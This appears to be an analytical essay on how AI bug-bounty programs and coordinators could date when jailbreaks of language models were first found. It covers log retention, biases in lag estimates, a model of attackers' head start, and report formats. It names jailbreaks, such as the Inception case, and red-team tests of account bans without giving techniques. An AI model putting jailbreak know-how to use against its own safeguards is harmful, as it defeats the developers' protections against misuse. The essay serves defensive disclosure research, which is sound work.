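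The 30-day retention rule for Fable 5, which took effect on June 9, 2026, also covered Anthropic's other most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applied the rule to prompts and answers on every platform that offered the models. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the data was deleted automatically after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists new jailbreaks among the things the data was kept to detect.

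Keeping logs for thirty days would not have been enough in the example. When the coordinator told the developer on day 58, the logs would have gone back only to day 28, three days after the finder's first success. If the finder had reported directly to the developer on day 40, the logs would have gone back to day 10. The coordinator's delay would therefore have lengthened the lag and left the developer with no logs to date the first success. A coordinator could prevent that loss by sending the developer the account name on the day a report arrives, with the finder's permission, and asking it to preserve the logs.

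Anthropic has since dropped the 30-day data retention requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing their data conflicted with privacy rules. But a developer that keeps no prompts can't look up when a jailbreak first worked, so the finder's own saved transcript may be the only evidence.

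### Biases when analysts combine reports

An analyst who combines many reports into an average faces further errors, most of which make the lag look too short.

| Source of bias | Effect on the estimated lag | Can internal data correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| First-report selection | Too short, because the dates of slower finders who succeeded earlier are missing | Partly, if the program keeps dated duplicates |
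| Waiting for a universal result | Too short if F is the date of the universal success, since a partial jailbreak worked earlier | Yes, while the session logs last |
| Scope exclusions | Probably too short, because no report alerts the developer to the excluded jailbreaks | Mostly not |
| Merged duplicates | Too short if a new wording gets the old one's notice date, too long if the analyst pairs the old U with the new N | Yes, if the program keeps each report separately |
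| Publication after a fix | Too short in public data, if jailbreaks that are hard to fix are also hard to notice | Yes, by including hidden reports |
| Coordinator delay | Too short if the analyst uses R as N, too long if the analyst uses the publication date | Yes, from the coordinator's messages |

The errors can add up. Suppose the success on day 25 was only partial, and the technique became universal on day 38. An analyst who knows only the dates of the universal success and the report, and assumes the developer learned of the jailbreak on day 40, would calculate a lag of 2 days. But when the developer heard of it, the universal jailbreak had worked for at least 20 days and the partial one for at least 33.

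A program on HackerOne should have much of the data it needs for the corrections. According to HackerOne's *Customer Reference*, the platform creates a dated entry when a report's status changes, and the entry for a duplicate can include the original report's number. The program could therefore group all duplicates with their originals and take the earliest F in each group. The entries may also preserve dates that later changes overwrote in the main record.

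Internal data can't make up for reports that nobody filed. Piao and colleagues classed 103 of 264 AI vendors as restrictive, meaning the vendors rejected reports of AI problems or had no channel for them. They also found that most public AI incidents concerned content safety, while vendors' policies concentrated on technical flaws. The kinds of misuse that the public hears about most therefore probably have the most missing reports. A developer's monitoring might catch some unreported jailbreaks, but those it never catches have no N.

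### Do finders' dates apply to attackers?

Bounty hunters report jailbreaks to the developer for payment, while people who misuse models have good reason to keep quiet. The records contain only the hunters' dates, so estimating how long attackers had a jailbreak requires an assumption about when attackers find jailbreaks relative to hunters.

A simple model shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose that both groups start searching on the day of release, that finders as a group discover a given jailbreak at an average rate of b per day, and that attackers discover it at a rate of a per day. The attackers' average head start is then:

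a/(a + b) × 1/b

Attackers' average head start is the chance that an attacker succeeds before any finder, multiplied by how much longer the finders then need on average. If finders take 30 days on average and attackers are equally fast, attackers are first half the time and the average head start is 15 days. With the same finders' dates, it would be 3 days if attackers took nine times as long as finders, and 27 days if they took one-ninth as long.

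Even so, the finders' dates limit attackers' average head start, which in this model can't exceed the 30 days that finders need, however many attackers there are. Attackers had little time to use a jailbreak alone if several finders reported it within a week of release, but they could have had months if nobody reported it for half a year.

Finders' working times can also help estimate how much effort an attacker would need. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer might adjust those times. In its example, the developer doesn't actually ban testers' accounts, but tells testers when it would have banned them and penalizes them for it. A separate team tries to get around the identity checks on new accounts. The developer uses that team's results to decide how much time to add for each ban, since a real attacker would have to replace each banned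 account.

Even adjusted times may not apply to attackers. An attacker may need only one answer, while a bounty hunter must make the technique work on a whole list of questions. An attacker can also copy a jailbreak from a forum in a minute. Hunters concentrate on topics that pay, so their discovery dates for biology questions may be a poor guide to those for fraud. The most serious problem is that attackers may use jailbreaks that no finder ever discovers. For those, the finders' average doesn't apply and the records set no upper limit.

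The reporting delay is even less informative than the search time. A hunter who waits three weeks for a higher reward gives attackers three more weeks to find or use the jailbreak, but the wait has no bearing on whether an attacker had it before she did.

Developers could replace part of the assumption with evidence by searching their logs for earlier uses of each reported jailbreak. In an invented example, a developer checks 20 jailbreaks and finds an earlier misuser for four of them. Attackers were then first in 20% of cases, and if finders take 30 days, the average head start is 6 days. If the search detects only half of the earlier misusers, the real share is 40% and the average head start is 12 days. A developer could measure how much the search misses by hiding known examples in the logs and counting how many it finds. The head-start estimate would still cover only reported jailbreaks.

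### A record that would date a jailbreak

Most of these corrections would be easier if programs recorded the right dates. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, and built an open-source reporting form that can send one report to several developers and coordinators. Ordinary software security has a more detailed model for dates. The standards body OASIS publishes the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a format for notices about software flaws.

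| Information needed | FLARE-AI | CSAF 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First partial success | No separate field | One optional discovery date |
| First reliable success | No separate field | The same discovery date |
| Account and session | Optional session identifier | None |
| Model version | Part of the system's identification | Product identifiers |
| Every duplicate | No field listed | Can hold several tracking numbers |
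| First known misuse | Asks whether harm has already occurred | Optional dates, for each product |
| Developer notice | Recipients can send status updates | Optional dated entry for each party |
| Fix | Recipients can send status updates | Optional list of remediations |

FLARE-AI requires a timestamp, but it isn't clear which event it should record. In their survey of existing forms, Longpre and colleagues defined the date category as when the issue "was discovered or occurred", which could be different days. The sample report in their paper appears to describe an attack that other researchers published in 2024, but the only date it shows is September 18, 2025, when the report was created. An analyst who took that as the discovery date would be wrong by at least eight months.

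CSAF separates some of these events. A coordinator can record an attempt to contact a vendor, and the status changes to "open" when the vendor acknowledges the report. The first entry's date shows when the message was sent, but the date of the acknowledgment is much better evidence of N. The format also allows a different date of first misuse for each product, which would suit a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. But it has only one discovery date, so a jailbreak record would need a second field to separate a partial success from a reliable one.

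FLARE-AI's main advantage for dating discoveries is that it can notify everyone at once. When CERT/CC handled the Inception jailbreak, X received notice 33 days after the first five companies. A report sent to all of them on the same day would have removed that difference, provided somebody at each company read it. FLARE-AI also replaces reporters' identities with one-way codes, which protects finders but makes account matching depend on the optional session identifier.

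More date fields would make the form longer, and the security researchers consulted by Longpre and colleagues warned that long forms discourage reports. FLARE-AI has six required fields. Adding fields for the first partial success, the first reliable success and the account would bring the total to nine, the same as 0DIN's form and four fewer than CERT/CC's. The program could fill in the dates of the notice and the fix itself. Finders should also be able to enter a range or "unknown", since a finder forced to choose a day may pick the day of the report.

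### Would finders give the true date?

A finder who has held a jailbreak for three months may not want to admit it. The public terms of Anthropic's and 0DIN's programs don't reduce a reward because of a long delay, but finders might worry that reviewers would hold it against them. 0DIN also bars anyone who has exploited a flaw for their own gain, and a long gap between success and report might make reviewers suspect this. Longpre and colleagues renamed a form field from "Policy violations" to "Potential policy violations" because the original implied that the reporter had done something wrong. A field that asks how long the finder waited could imply the same thing.

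Suppose a program pays $35,000 but deducts $5,000 for a long delay. An honest finder receives $30,000. A finder who falsely claims a later discovery date receives $35,000, or nothing if the developer catches the lie. Honesty therefore pays more on average only if the chance of detection is above 5,000/35,000, or about 14%. Anthropic could probably catch more than 14% of such lies about sessions on its test version, because it has the logs. 0DIN could not without the developer's help. If the program instead deducted the entire reward for a long delay, an honest finder would receive nothing, so honesty would never pay more than lying, even if detection were certain.

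If programs paid extra for early discoveries, finders would have the opposite incentive, to claim they succeeded sooner than they did. A developer could guard against false dates in either direction by paying the same whatever the date and checking a random sample of the reported dates against session logs. It could also promise not to punish finders for earlier unauthorized testing that they disclose, and ask for the date only after it has set the reward.
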